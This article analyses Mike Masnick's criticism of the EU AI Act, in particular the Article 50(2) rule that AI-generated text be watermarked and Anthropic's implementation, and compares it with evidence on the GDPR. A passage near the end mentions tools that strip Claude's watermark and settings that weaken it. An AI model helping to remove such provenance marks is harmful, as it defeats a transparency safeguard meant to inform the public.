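# Mike Masnick's views on the EU AI Act and European AI regulation

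## Mike Masnick and the EU AI Act

Mike Masnick is an American technology policy writer who founded the website Techdirt in 1997 and still edits it. He also runs a small think tank, the Copia Institute, and hosts the podcast Ctrl-Alt-Speech with the journalist Ben Whitelaw. Much of his work defends Section 230, the US law that generally shields online services from liability for what their users post. His paper *Protocols, Not Platforms* (2019) argued that open technical standards would do more for online speech than rules aimed at a few giant platforms. In 2024 he joined the board of Bluesky, a social network that runs on such a standard. He has complained for years, often about Europe, that governments write internet law in a panic and that the biggest companies are best able to cope with it. After the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a plan for "tech sovereignty" in June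 2026, he wrote on Techdirt that Europe "has mostly itself to blame" for having to choose between American and Chinese platforms.

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024, applies in stages until August 2028, and binds any company that offers AI in the EU, wherever the company is based. Masnick's main attack on it, *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026), concerns one paragraph of the 144-page law, the rule that providers must mark AI-generated text.

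### What the Act requires

The Act sorts uses of AI into tiers by the harm they could do. It bans uses in the top tier outright, and the European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine such bans. One is on social scoring, which means rating people on their supposed trustworthiness rather than on something established like their credit record.

The next tier covers high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs. Companies may sell these products, but first they must set up risk management, check their data quality, keep logs, provide for human oversight and pass a conformity assessment, a formal check that the product meets the rules. Gabriele Mazzini, the Commission official who led the drafting, told Samila in *Artificial intelligence in Europe* that most of the Act's provisions concern this tier and that it burdens companies the most.

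The next tier down covers uses where people might not realise a machine is involved. A customer-service chatbot is lawful, but its users have to know it is a chatbot. A spam filter falls in the lowest tier, where the Act imposes almost no requirements.

One product can fall into several tiers at once. A tutoring program that evaluates pupils and steers their learning is a high-risk system, which an entrepreneur could sell in Europe after meeting the duties above. But the Act bans one feature such a program might include, reading pupils' emotions to adapt to their frustration. *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, an essay in the European economic policy newsletter Silicon Continent, overstates the law's effect when it describes an American entrepreneur who would stay out of Europe because a tutoring program that adapts to each pupil "would soon be illegal" there.

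Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many different tasks, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. Mazzini (2025), in *EU AI Act*, a set of slides for a talk in Zurich, divides these rules into two levels. Every provider has to:

- keep technical documentation, including the computing power and energy used;
- give information to the companies that build products on the model;
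- have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two of these unless the model poses a systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk once training has taken at least 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), and the European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. They must notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model.

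Article 50 sets out the transparency duties. Providers of chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with AI. The rule Masnick objects to is Article 50(2), which requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can detect its origin. Deployers, meaning the businesses and public bodies that use a system, must disclose image, audio and video deepfakes, as Taylor Wessing's *The EU's high-stakes bet on taming deepfakes* explains, and tell people when they are running emotion recognition on them. They must also label AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

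The highest fine, for a banned practice, is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, a figure that Legiscope's *EU AI Act Effective Dates* also gives. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, including breaches of Article 50, and for providers of general-purpose models. They can reach €7.5 million or 1% for giving regulators false information. The limit is the higher amount for large companies and the lower amount for small ones, so a start-up with €2 million in turnover that fails to mark its output risks at most €60,000 rather than €15 million.

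Nearly all of this is ex ante regulation, meaning rules that a company must meet before or while it offers a product, whether or not anyone has been harmed. The alternative is ex post liability, which arises only after harm. Under the AI Act, for example, the maker of a hiring program has to examine its data for bias and arrange human oversight before selling it, and regulators can fine a maker who skips those steps even if the program turns out to be fair. Under ex post liability, nobody checks the program beforehand, but a woman it rejected could sue and win damages if the court found discrimination. Mazzini described the American approach to Samila as ex post, letting innovation proceed and leaving remedies to the courts, and he conceded that Europe's approach can constrain innovation while it is still happening. The marking rule is a clear case of ex ante regulation because it covers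 a generated birthday poem as well as a generated forgery.

### When each part applies

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and changed its dates through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which was published in the Official Journal nine days before many of the high-risk rules were due to start. The dates below follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which reflects the amendments.

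| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, staff AI literacy and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models; governance bodies |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50; enforcement of the bans, the transparency rules and the general-purpose model duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material; deadline for generative systems on the market before 2 August 2026 to comply with Article 50(2) |
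| 2 August 2027 | Each member state should have at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for testing AI, in operation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as recruitment (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices (originally August 2027) |

The marking rule applies to new generative systems from 2 August 2026 and to older ones from 2 December 2026, a year before the rules on CV-sorting software start. High-risk systems already on sale when their date arrives are exempt until their makers significantly change the design, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

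The delay arose because the technical standards that set out what compliance with the Act means for companies in practice are late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing since updated to October 2026, the two European standards bodies responsible missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard only in October 2026. The late standards and slow preparation by national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected, according to the amending regulation.

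### What Masnick has written about it

Masnick's August 2026 post discusses the marking rule in Article 50(2), the accompanying voluntary code of practice, and how the AI company Anthropic chose to comply. He had discussed the same subject on Ctrl-Alt-Speech the week before. There is no known signed post by him on the risk tiers or the duties for general-purpose models, and his dislike of the marking rule does not show what he thinks of other provisions, such as the ban on social scoring.

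Masnick describes the AI Act as a whole as "aimed at a threat that never really materialized", by which he means deepfakes that fool people. This wording is broader than his argument, because only a small part of the Act deals with deepfakes. Mazzini's slides describe the original approach as "99% product legislation", with some simple rules for bans and transparency added. The case for making a company test its recruitment software does not depend on whether deepfakes became a serious problem. Masnick's complaint makes sense when applied to Article 50, which is the fairest way to read it.

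Other people also write about the Act on Techdirt, and readers can easily mistake their opinions for Masnick's. In July 2026, for example, Glyn Moody argued there that recent developments in generative AI were already outpacing the Act. Masnick's own Techdirt post that month on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, criticized Anthropic for its position on American policy.

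### Whether the EU rushed

In explaining where the marking rule came from, Masnick writes that the EU "rushed out" the AI Act as language-model tools became popular. He says the EU did not want to be slow again, as it believes (wrongly, in his view) it had been with social media.

The dates don't fit for the Act as a whole. The Commission got its political mandate to work on AI in 2019 and published its proposal on 21 April 2021. OpenAI launched ChatGPT nineteen months later, on 30 November 2022. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, settled its position on 6 December 2022, and Parliament followed in June 2023. Negotiators announced a deal on 8 December 2023, and the law appeared in the Official Journal in July 2024, more than three years after the proposal.

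Masnick's June 2026 Techdirt post quotes at length from an article in The Economist that gets the chronology right. The article mocks the EU for boasting in 2021 about regulating AI, before the public had used ChatGPT. Nick Clegg, the former British deputy prime minister and former Meta executive, made the same complaint in September 2026, calling the Act a "dog's dinner" built before ChatGPT (Constantin, 2026, *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework*). If Clegg is right, the problem is that the EU moved too early, which is nearly the opposite of what Masnick says.

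But the claim is much more accurate about the parts of the 2024 Act that were added after the 2021 draft. That draft contained the risk tiers, the high-risk duties and a short article on transparency. It had no rules for general-purpose models, as Mazzini confirmed to Samila. The Council had added a few provisions on general-purpose AI to its text by the time ChatGPT appeared, but the two-level system now in force took shape in the 2023 negotiations.

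In a September 2025 interview with the Neue Zürcher Zeitung, which Silicon Continent quotes, Mazzini gave an unflattering account of that year, describing "enormous time pressure" and "apocalyptic scenarios". ChatGPT came out when the Council was a week from finishing its draft. An open letter then called for a pause in AI development, and the Commission's president raised the possibility of human extinction in a speech. Legislators added a new section to a nearly finished law whose risk categories predated generative AI, although they could have started a separate process for the new models.

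In an earlier conversation with Samila, in the summer of 2024, Mazzini said the negotiators had to decide "very quickly" how to tell ordinary models from those with systemic risk, and they settled on training compute as "the only somewhat clear criterion". The Biden administration's executive order on AI, which he says played a key role in their thinking, came out on 30 October 2023, less than six weeks before the deal. In his slides, he calls the resulting rules vague and says they leave essential details to a code of practice.

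Mazzini is not a neutral witness, since he wrote the draft and is blaming what others added to it. There is also evidence that the problem was visible well before the panic. In Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI risk, recalls that the institute and others warned in August 2021 that the draft did not address general-purpose AI. By his account, the EU had more than a year to deal with the gap calmly and mostly didn't. That delay probably helps explain the rush at the end.

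The 2021 draft already required people to disclose deepfakes they made with AI, so Masnick is right that deepfakes were an early worry, though the worry came before language models became popular, not after. The draft did not require providers to mark their output in machine-readable form, and its deepfake rule covered images, audio and video but not text. Negotiators added the marking requirement and the coverage of text in 2023, under the pressure Mazzini describes. "Rushed out" is therefore wrong about the AI Act as a whole but fairly accurate about Article 50(2), the rule Masnick objects to and the only part his argument depends on.

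The motive he suggests, regret over social media, is harder to confirm. It may have played a part, but Mazzini told the Swiss newspaper that "everyone was keen to pass a law fast" to have something to show voters, because the terms of the Commission and the Parliament were due to end in spring 2024.

Haste also doesn't explain all of the Act's troubles. Silicon Continent points out that the high-risk categories and the many-layered enforcement system both predate ChatGPT. In *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?*, a commentary on the same Mazzini interview, Erixon likewise rejects the idea that the general-purpose rules are the whole problem, and sees faults in the Act's basic legal concepts. The postponements of 2026 partly support this view. The EU had to postpone the high-risk rules for over a year, even though its officials had been working on them since before the 2021 proposal, while the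 hurried rules on general-purpose models took effect on schedule.

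## The rule that AI-generated text must be marked

Article 50(2) requires a mark that lets people detect that a machine made or altered the content. The marking method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The provision does not specify a technique, and it exempts systems that only assist with standard editing.

The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* sets out how the marking should work in practice. Bontcheva, Bechmann and other academics finished it on 10 June 2026 after working with more than a hundred companies and organisations. Under the code, most content should carry both signed metadata, which is a tamper-evident note attached to the file, and an imperceptible watermark in the content itself. Plain text needs only the watermark, because the metadata is lost when someone copies the words into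 an email. Signatories must watermark any text longer than 200 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Signatories also have to provide a detector, in most cases free of charge. The public must be able to check any AI-generated images, audio or video it may see. The code describes text watermarks as less reliable, and it lets companies limit the text detector to vetted users such as regulators, journalists, researchers and schools until better methods are available.

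Anthropic signed in July 2026, as one of about 190 signatories. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the company chose a version of SynthID-Text, a method Google DeepMind published in 2024, and applies it worldwide. Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) notes that Google has marked text from its Gemini models since 2024, and Google drew far less anger for doing so.

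### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time, giving every possible next token a probability and then drawing one at random. In Anthropic's example, a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and" could continue with "overcast" or "grey", and a random number determines which one the model picks. A watermarked model replaces that random number with one computed from a secret key and the previous few words. The result still looks random to a reader, but anyone with the key can repeat the calculation and check whether the words match it more often than they would by chance.

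A simplified version shows why length matters. Suppose the key divides all possible next words at each point in a text into two halves, and words in one half count as "matches". A person writing without the key will choose a match 50% of the time. A watermarked model favours matches where more than one word would fit, and reaches 60%. It can't get near 100% because often only one word fits. For example, the next word after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia" has to be "Mathematica".

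In a passage of 50 words, the watermarked model produces about 30 matches, compared with 25 expected by chance. The standard deviation, the usual size of a random fluctuation, is the square root of 50 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 3.5, so the model is only 1.4 standard deviations above chance. A human writer would produce at least that many matches about one time in ten. In 1,000 words, the model produces about 600 matches, compared with 500 expected by chance. The standard deviation is then 15.8, so the model is 6.3 standard deviations above chance, which would happen in less than one in a billion human-written texts.

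The code's threshold falls between the two. At 200 words, the model gets 120 matches against an average of 100 for human text, a difference of 2.8 standard deviations. A university that treated 120 matches as proof would wrongly flag about three in every thousand honest short answers. That is a good reason not to give the detector to people who would take its result at face value.

In real prose, the evidence comes from a minority of the words. In a sample paragraph of 55 words, Every finds eight places where a similar word could have been used. Code has fewer such places, because a program with the wrong term may not run.

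Masnick explains the method as a bias that makes the tool slightly more likely to choose certain words. That is right for any single step, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the same words are favoured throughout. The favoured words change with the preceding words, so "grey" can be favoured after one phrase and not after another.

### What Masnick objects to

Masnick thinks people are right to be upset about Claude's watermark "but for the wrong reasons, aimed at the wrong target". He believes many of them are upset because they won't be able to cheat any more, and he has no sympathy for them.

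Masnick is nearly as dismissive of the complaint that watermarking makes the model choose worse words. John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, had made it fiercely four days earlier in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (Gruber, 2026). Gruber finds it unacceptable for a tool to give up "an iota" of clarity or quality to hide clues in the text. Masnick answers that someone who has AI write for them has already handed over the choice of words, and is free to pick better ones. He takes the complaint more seriously where Claude is only editing, since it might nudge a writer's own prose towards particular synonyms, but he sees that as a reason to use the tool differently.

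A better answer than Masnick's is that readers evidently don't notice watermarking. Anthropic reports that Google DeepMind served watermarked text to some Gemini users and found no statistically significant difference in how often they gave a thumbs up or down. Human raters who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality either. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) also reports that experts reject the claim that watermarking degrades AI writing. Ratings can't refute an objection of principle like Gruber's, though.

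Masnick says the EU wanted the rule to stop deepfakes from fooling people, but deceptive deepfakes have not become the problem that everyone feared. He does see a large group of people who are hostile to any use of AI. A watermark would show them only whether a writer used AI, although the uses differ enormously. To illustrate the range, he cites the REAL Rating, which scores the degree of AI involvement from one to five, and his own habit of having AI review his drafts without writing them. He expects the hostile group to use the mark against people who did nothing wrong, so the harm from the rule would fall on legitimate users. In a follow-up a week later, Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026), he says he was thinking of non-native English speakers and some disabled people.

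### Whether deepfakes became a problem

Masnick argues that people have correctly called out most AI-altered content. He thinks the more common problem is that people caught on genuine video claim it is a deepfake, usually without success. The evidence on elections largely supports him. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton examined 78 election deepfakes in 2024 and found that half were not meant to deceive. The makers of the deceptive ones could have achieved much the same effect cheaply without AI.

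Fraud is harder to reconcile with his view that the threat never arrived. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, including the finance chief, were deepfakes. Romero-Moreno's law article *The enforced technical mandate* describes a "rapid escalation" of such fraud as criminals sell the tools to one another as a service. This is a lawyer's description of a trend and doesn't measure total losses.

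Masnick's statement that deepfakes "aren't really much of a problem" is wrong as he wrote it, and sexual deepfakes are the clearest counterexample. In 2019 the security firm Deeptrace found that 96% of the deepfake videos it could locate online were non-consensual pornography. The EU considered the harm serious enough to ban AI systems that generate such material, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

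He could reply that he was discussing deepfakes meant to fool people. A woman whose face appears in a pornographic video suffers even if every viewer knows it is fake, so a mark saying "made with AI" would do little for her. Sexual deepfakes therefore justify the ban much more than they justify Article 50(2). The Arup case doesn't support the marking rule much either, since a mark only works if the criminals use a system that adds one and somebody checks for it during the call.

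All these examples are images, audio or video, so they don't justify marking text. But the case for marking text includes other risks. Bontcheva and colleagues also list misinformation, manipulation at scale, fraud, impersonation and consumer deception. Someone who worries about fake product reviews or machine-written news sites could accept everything Masnick says about deepfakes and still want the rule.

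Paul Friedl comes closer to the rule's real weakness in Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (2026), where he objects that Article 50(2) applies one technical fix to many different kinds of deception, whatever the risk. He would rather the EU identify which synthetic content is deceptive and respond to each kind in its own context, through a permanent forum where a regulator requires AI companies, platforms and researchers to cooperate. Unlike Masnick, Friedl thinks the dangers are serious, but both think a rule covering all AI-generated text is a poor way to address them.

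### Whether a watermark is only a yes or no

Masnick says the watermark reduces every kind of use to the question "did this use AI at all". That overstates what it can detect. The mark lives only in words the model chose, so the score depends on how many of those words are in the final text. Here is what the simplified figures above give for an article of 1,000 words:

| How the writer used Claude | Words Claude chose | Expected matches | Standard deviations above chance |
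|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for criticism, then revised alone | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| Had it correct spelling and grammar | 30 | 503 | 0.2 |
| Had it rewrite half the article | 500 | 550 | 3.2 |
| Had it translate or write the whole article | 1,000 | 600 | 6.3 |

Masnick's own way of working belongs in the top row. If he asks a model for comments on a draft and makes the changes himself, the text has no watermark. Proofreading by a model leaves barely any detectable mark. He concedes on Techdirt that the mark is less likely to show in most text that a model has merely processed, which fits poorly with his "at all".

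His complaint is much stronger for the bottom row. A nurse who writes an article in Polish and has Claude translate it gets the same score as someone who typed a one-line request and pasted the answer, because Claude chose every English word in both cases. Anthropic confirms that translations carry the watermark and that the check cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. A more detailed detector wouldn't help the nurse. The code lets companies report what proportion of a text came from AI, but the correct figure for the nurse's article would be 100%, which doesn't show who supplied the ideas. The people with most to fear from the mark therefore do include the non-native speakers Masnick wants to protect.

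### False accusations and the missing detector

Some people will be accused of using AI when they used none. This already happens to people who write in a second language, because ordinary AI detectors have no watermark key and judge by style. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven such detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of them. A watermark check ignores style, so a student who used no AI would face only the small risk of a chance match, and would be safer than before if schools relied on keys instead of these detectors. But schools can't rely on one company's key alone, since it won't detect text from a rival's model.

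Masnick is more worried about accusations in which the detector is right but the accuser draws the wrong conclusion. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* raises the concern that people will treat a watermark as a clear sign of wrongdoing even when the author had good reason to use AI. In *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think*, a post for the Glasgow University research centre CREATe, Edwards (2026) reports that some fiction writers expect misleading marks to wreck their reputations. These are predictions, and none describes anyone who has lost a job or failed a course over a Claude watermark.

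For now such cases should be rare, because hardly anyone can run the check. In early December 2026 AI's opponents still had no detector for Claude's text, although Masnick writes that they have "been handed a detector". Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes the text detector as a private preview for regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups and selected businesses. A stranger with a grudge against a novelist can't use it, but a university can, and accusations of AI use do some of their worst damage at universities. Anthropic plans to widen access, and the code allows the restriction only for a limited time.

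Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI computer scientist whose 2022 proposal is the basis for this family of watermarks, sees the same restriction as a failure. Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise...*, reports that Aaronson was "gratified" to see the law pass but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, similarly complains that software can read the marks but the person looking at the content cannot. Even for images and video, which the public should be able to check, Indicator found that the tools need work after testing those of thirteen companies.

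Satisfying both Aaronson and Masnick is difficult. A detector open to everyone would let readers check a suspicious news article, but it would also let them search a stranger's blog for a reason to denounce it. If the detector stays closed, most of the harm Masnick predicts won't happen, but the rule will do little for the ordinary people it was meant to inform.

Edwards thinks that what people infer from a watermark is a problem for social norms, not Anthropic's fault. She has her own doubts about the rule because she expects ordinary users to accept automatic marks and unscrupulous ones to evade them, as happened with laws that required labels on spam. Guillaume Meyer, a developer, has already released a tool that he says strips Claude's watermark. Replacing every word also removes it, and on six older Claude models a developer can weaken it by changing the settings that control how the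 model samples words. A public detector also helps forgers test whether they have removed the mark, according to Verfassungsblog.

This supports Masnick's conclusion better than his claim about deepfakes does. If determined deceivers can remove the mark and honest users keep it, suspicion will fall mostly on honest users. Edwards says most people won't bother with removal tools, so the rule may still catch plenty of careless deception.

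In a follow-up on Techdirt, Masnick raises a separate concern about privacy. He draws on a report by the human rights group WITNESS about C2PA, the industry standard for attaching signed metadata to images and other files. WITNESS imagines a documentary filmmaker who anonymously sends damning footage to a press freedom organisation, not knowing that her editing software has attached her name to the file. Masnick worries that governments could combine marking rules with identity checks. The risk is real for metadata, but it doesn't apply to Claude's text watermark, which Anthropic says contains nothing that could identify a user. Masnick is also milder in this post than in his first, writing that the risk doesn't mean nobody should use watermarks.

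### The law or Anthropic's choice

Masnick puts most of the blame on the EU, but he concedes on Techdirt that Anthropic marked more than it had to. He says the code does not require marking text that a model only cleaned up, translated or spellchecked. (Article 50(2) itself contains the exemption for standard editing.) Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, draws an unflattering contrast between a proofread email, which gets a mark, and an article written entirely by AI, which a publisher may run without a label. This contrast mixes the duty to watermark with the duty to label. An editor who reviews the article and takes responsibility for it can leave off the visible label, but the invisible watermark stays.

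Masnick considers whether Anthropic's approach is "malicious compliance" and decides that it is more complicated, because the company would have to separate one kind of request from another. Edwards defends the choice more firmly. She points out that an exemption from the duty to mark does not forbid marking, and that the rule would be close to useless if the law forbade marks on anything short of fully generated text. The code encourages companies to build the watermark into the model, where it affects everything the model writes. Anthropic could have tried to exempt translations, which would have helped the people Masnick is most concerned about. The choice makes almost no practical difference for light proofreading.

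Masnick is more sceptical about Anthropic's decision to mark text worldwide. The company says it has no "durable" way yet to limit the watermark by region, but he has "a little difficulty believing that" because websites routinely block visitors by country. He reasons that a company able to build a text watermark can manage basic geoblocking.

Limiting the watermark to Europe is harder than blocking a website there, though. The AI Act also covers companies outside the EU when people use their systems' output inside it, and text can cross borders after it is generated. An American firm might run its customer service on Claude from a server in Ohio and send the answers to customers in Lyon. Anthropic would see only the server. Masnick is probably right that the company could switch the watermark off for many users who have nothing to do with Europe, though it would make some mistakes. United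 Nations University offers a more ordinary explanation than technical impossibility: a single version for the whole world is simpler and cheaper to run.

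## The GDPR comparison and the cost of compliance

Masnick has long complained that European technology rules written with Google and Facebook in mind end up protecting those companies. His main example is the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, which has applied since 25 May 2018.

The argument is that compliance is largely a fixed cost. A company has to pay for legal advice, a data audit and new software before it can lawfully serve its first customer, and the bill is much the same whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. A large firm can easily absorb this, but a small one may close or never start. The large firm then gains those customers, so a law meant to restrain it increases its market share.

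As an invented example, suppose compliance costs every advertising firm €200,000 a year, and firms normally make a profit of 8% of turnover. A firm with a turnover of €2 million makes €160,000, so compliance leaves it with a loss of €40,000. A firm with a turnover of €2 billion makes €160 million and loses about 0.1% of that. If compliance instead cost every firm 1% of its turnover, each would lose an eighth of its profit.

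Compliance costs are partly fixed and partly grow with the company. Answering people who ask to see their data costs more as a company gains users, and fines under the GDPR can reach 4% of worldwide revenue. The fixed part can also be small. An anonymous software developer commented on one of Masnick's posts that building the GDPR features for an employer's products had taken about 300 hours. But writing code is only part of the expense. Mert Demirer and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the GDPR had made data about 20% more expensive for European firms on average.

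### From trackers to advertising revenue

In *Just As Expected* (Techdirt, October 2018), Masnick wrote that the first data on the GDPR showed Google was the big winner. He said he had predicted this because Google and Facebook are "big enough to manage the regulatory burden" and start-ups are not.

The data came from Cliqz, a German company, and its subsidiary Ghostery. The two companies counted trackers, which are pieces of code from outside firms that record what people do on a website, often for advertising. Ghostery's *GDPR* (2018) compares the number of trackers on 2,000 popular websites in April 2018, the month before the law began to apply, with the number in July. The average per page fell by almost 4% for visitors in the EU and rose by 8% for visitors in the United States.

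Cliqz also measured each tracker's reach, the share of page loads on which it appears. Small advertising trackers lost between 18% and 31% of their reach in Europe and Facebook lost 7%, while Google gained 1%, according to the marketing research firm WARC. Masnick reported the result fairly, mentioning Facebook's loss and calling the fall in trackers "certainly a win for users". But he wrote in his headline that the GDPR had made Google "even more dominant", and Google's relative gain came almost entirely from its rivals' losses. Ghostery, in its own write-up, said only that Google "maintained" its share.

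Cliqz had a commercial interest in the finding. It made a privacy browser with its own search engine, which competed with Google, and Ghostery's main product blocks trackers. Another weakness is that the sample consists of people who used these products and agreed to share data. According to *WhoTracks.Me* (2018), the paper that describes the dataset, the volume of data rose from an average of about 100 million page loads a month to over 300 million from April 2018. The pool of users therefore changed around the month that Cliqz used as its baseline.

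Even so, researchers at Oxford's Reuters Institute found much the same pattern on European news sites over the same months. *Changes in Third-Party Content on European News Websites after GDPR* reported Google content on 96% of the sites, with no significant drop, and Facebook content on 70%, down five percentage points.

Masnick's second post, *Another Report Shows The GDPR Benefited Google And Facebook*, appeared on Techdirt in June 2019 and relied on the Wall Street Journal. Facebook's advertising revenue in Europe grew by 40% in 2018, and Google's revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa grew by 20%, while Europe's digital advertising market as a whole grew by 14%.

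These figures are weak evidence about the GDPR, which applied for only seven months of 2018. Facebook's revenue grew by 37% worldwide that year, nearly as fast as in Europe. Revenue at Google's parent company grew by 23% worldwide, slightly faster than in the region that included the EU. Both companies were outgrowing their competitors in places where the law did not apply.

Masnick gets stronger support from L'Oréal's chief digital officer, who said in the same article that the company had decided to concentrate its advertising on Google, Facebook and Amazon because they had "the capabilities" to treat data properly. Masnick found the idea of Facebook treating data properly laughable, but he could see why an advertiser would believe it. He wrote that Google and Facebook had opposed a law that helped them because compliance was expensive for them too, though less ruinous than for smaller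 firms.

### What economists found

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) ran the best-known academic test, published as *Privacy and Market Concentration* in the peer-reviewed journal Management Science. During 2018, they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites as if from France and recorded which outside technology vendors each site used. These vendors include advertising networks as well as services that host videos or count visitors.

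To measure concentration, they squared each vendor's percentage share of the market and added up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000 on this index, and four equal firms score 2,500. The table gives the averages that Johnson and colleagues found:

| Measure | Just before the GDPR | One week after | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors per website | 14.5 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Advertising vendors per website | 4.4 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
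| Concentration, all vendors | 146 | 171 | about 146 |
| Concentration, advertising vendors | 348 | 436 | about 370 |

Within a week of the GDPR taking effect, websites dropped about 15% of their vendors, mostly keeping the large ones, and concentration among vendors rose by 17%. When a site used Google's advertising platform alongside a rival and dropped one of the two, it kept Google 98.9% of the time. By the end of the year the overall effect had disappeared, though advertising was still about 6% more concentrated than before.

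The recovery may have happened because the GDPR caused only a brief shock, or because websites relaxed once they saw that nobody was enforcing the law, since regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. In the second case, stricter enforcement could have made the concentration last. Johnson and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right because they had no comparable group of websites that the GDPR didn't affect, so they put most weight on the first week.

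Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2020) followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that market concentration rose, with most firms losing market share and Google gaining it. They observed the sites as an American visitor would see them, so their result depends on websites having changed their behaviour for all visitors, including those outside the EU.

Both studies support Masnick's conclusion better than they support his explanation. Websites dropped the small vendors, often within days of the deadline, and a vendor could be dropped even if it could afford compliance and had paid for it. Ghostery suggests that site owners saw large vendors as safer, and that Google may have used its position to press publishers to work with fewer advertising firms. If Google did so, the remedy would be competition law, and a privacy law that was cheaper to comply with would not have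 helped much.

Other research looks at small firms and new entrants. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found in 2022 that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the GDPR and that launches of new apps fell by half. In the same year, Chinchih Chen, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente estimated that the law had cut the profits of companies exposed to it by 8% on average, and those of small technology companies by almost twice as much. These findings closely fit Masnick's argument and are stronger evidence than anything he cites.

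### Privacy and Europe's other problems

In the comments on both posts, readers told Masnick that he was judging the GDPR by the wrong standard. They said its purpose was privacy, and one added that as long as people got privacy, any effect on Google's dominance was "utterly irrelevant". They also had a point about the law's origins, because the GDPR updated a directive from 1995, before Google or Facebook existed, although Brussels did later become hostile to both companies.

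Masnick answered that the two goals can't be separated. He wrote that people have little privacy because they have few alternatives, and that the law was wiping out "competition and innovation that might actually protect our privacy". His critic replied that Europe had tried competition for two decades and privacy had only got worse.

The figures from Johnson and colleagues are awkward for both of them. The number of vendors recovered as concentration fell back, so by this measure the privacy gain faded along with the harm to competition. In advertising both effects persisted, with about 6% fewer vendors per site and about 6% higher concentration. Someone who cares mainly about avoiding tracking could reasonably accept that trade, and in his posts Masnick gives no reason to reject it except his hope that competition would have done better.

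In June 2026 Masnick extended the argument from advertising to all European technology. *The EU Wants To Grow Homegrown Tech* (Masnick, 2026) quotes The Economist at length on why European governments depend on American companies for cloud computing, data analysis and satellite launches. The magazine blames decades of over-regulation. It says Google or OpenAI, with their "hordes of compliance staff", can easily absorb the cost of complex data rules, while European rivals usually lack the scale to do so.

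That passage also gives the main rival explanation, which is that European firms lack scale. According to The Economist, this is partly because the EU's single market is still fragmented, making it hard for firms to grow beyond their home country. Scarce capital is another cause. Mario Draghi found in his 2024 report on competitiveness that the EU raises just 5% of the world's venture capital, compared with 52% for the United States. He also says compliance costs create barriers to entry, so he partly agrees with Masnick. Google already handled more than 90% of searches in most European countries before the GDPR applied, so the law can't have created its dominance there.

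Bruegel's *The European Union needs more than the digital omnibus* (2026) makes a similar case in its title. The omnibus is the EU's package of measures to cut the cost of its digital laws. The European Digital SME Alliance, a trade association for small European technology firms, welcomed the package but also warned that simplification alone wouldn't reduce dependence on foreign technology. It wants governments to favour European suppliers.

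Masnick asks in the same post whether the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act were not "supposed to solve all of this already". He has long criticised both as too vague in some ways and too restrictive in others, though he credits the EU with weighing the trade-offs over a long process. He sees the Commission's new plan as a sign that the two laws have not yet produced the local competition the Commission promised.

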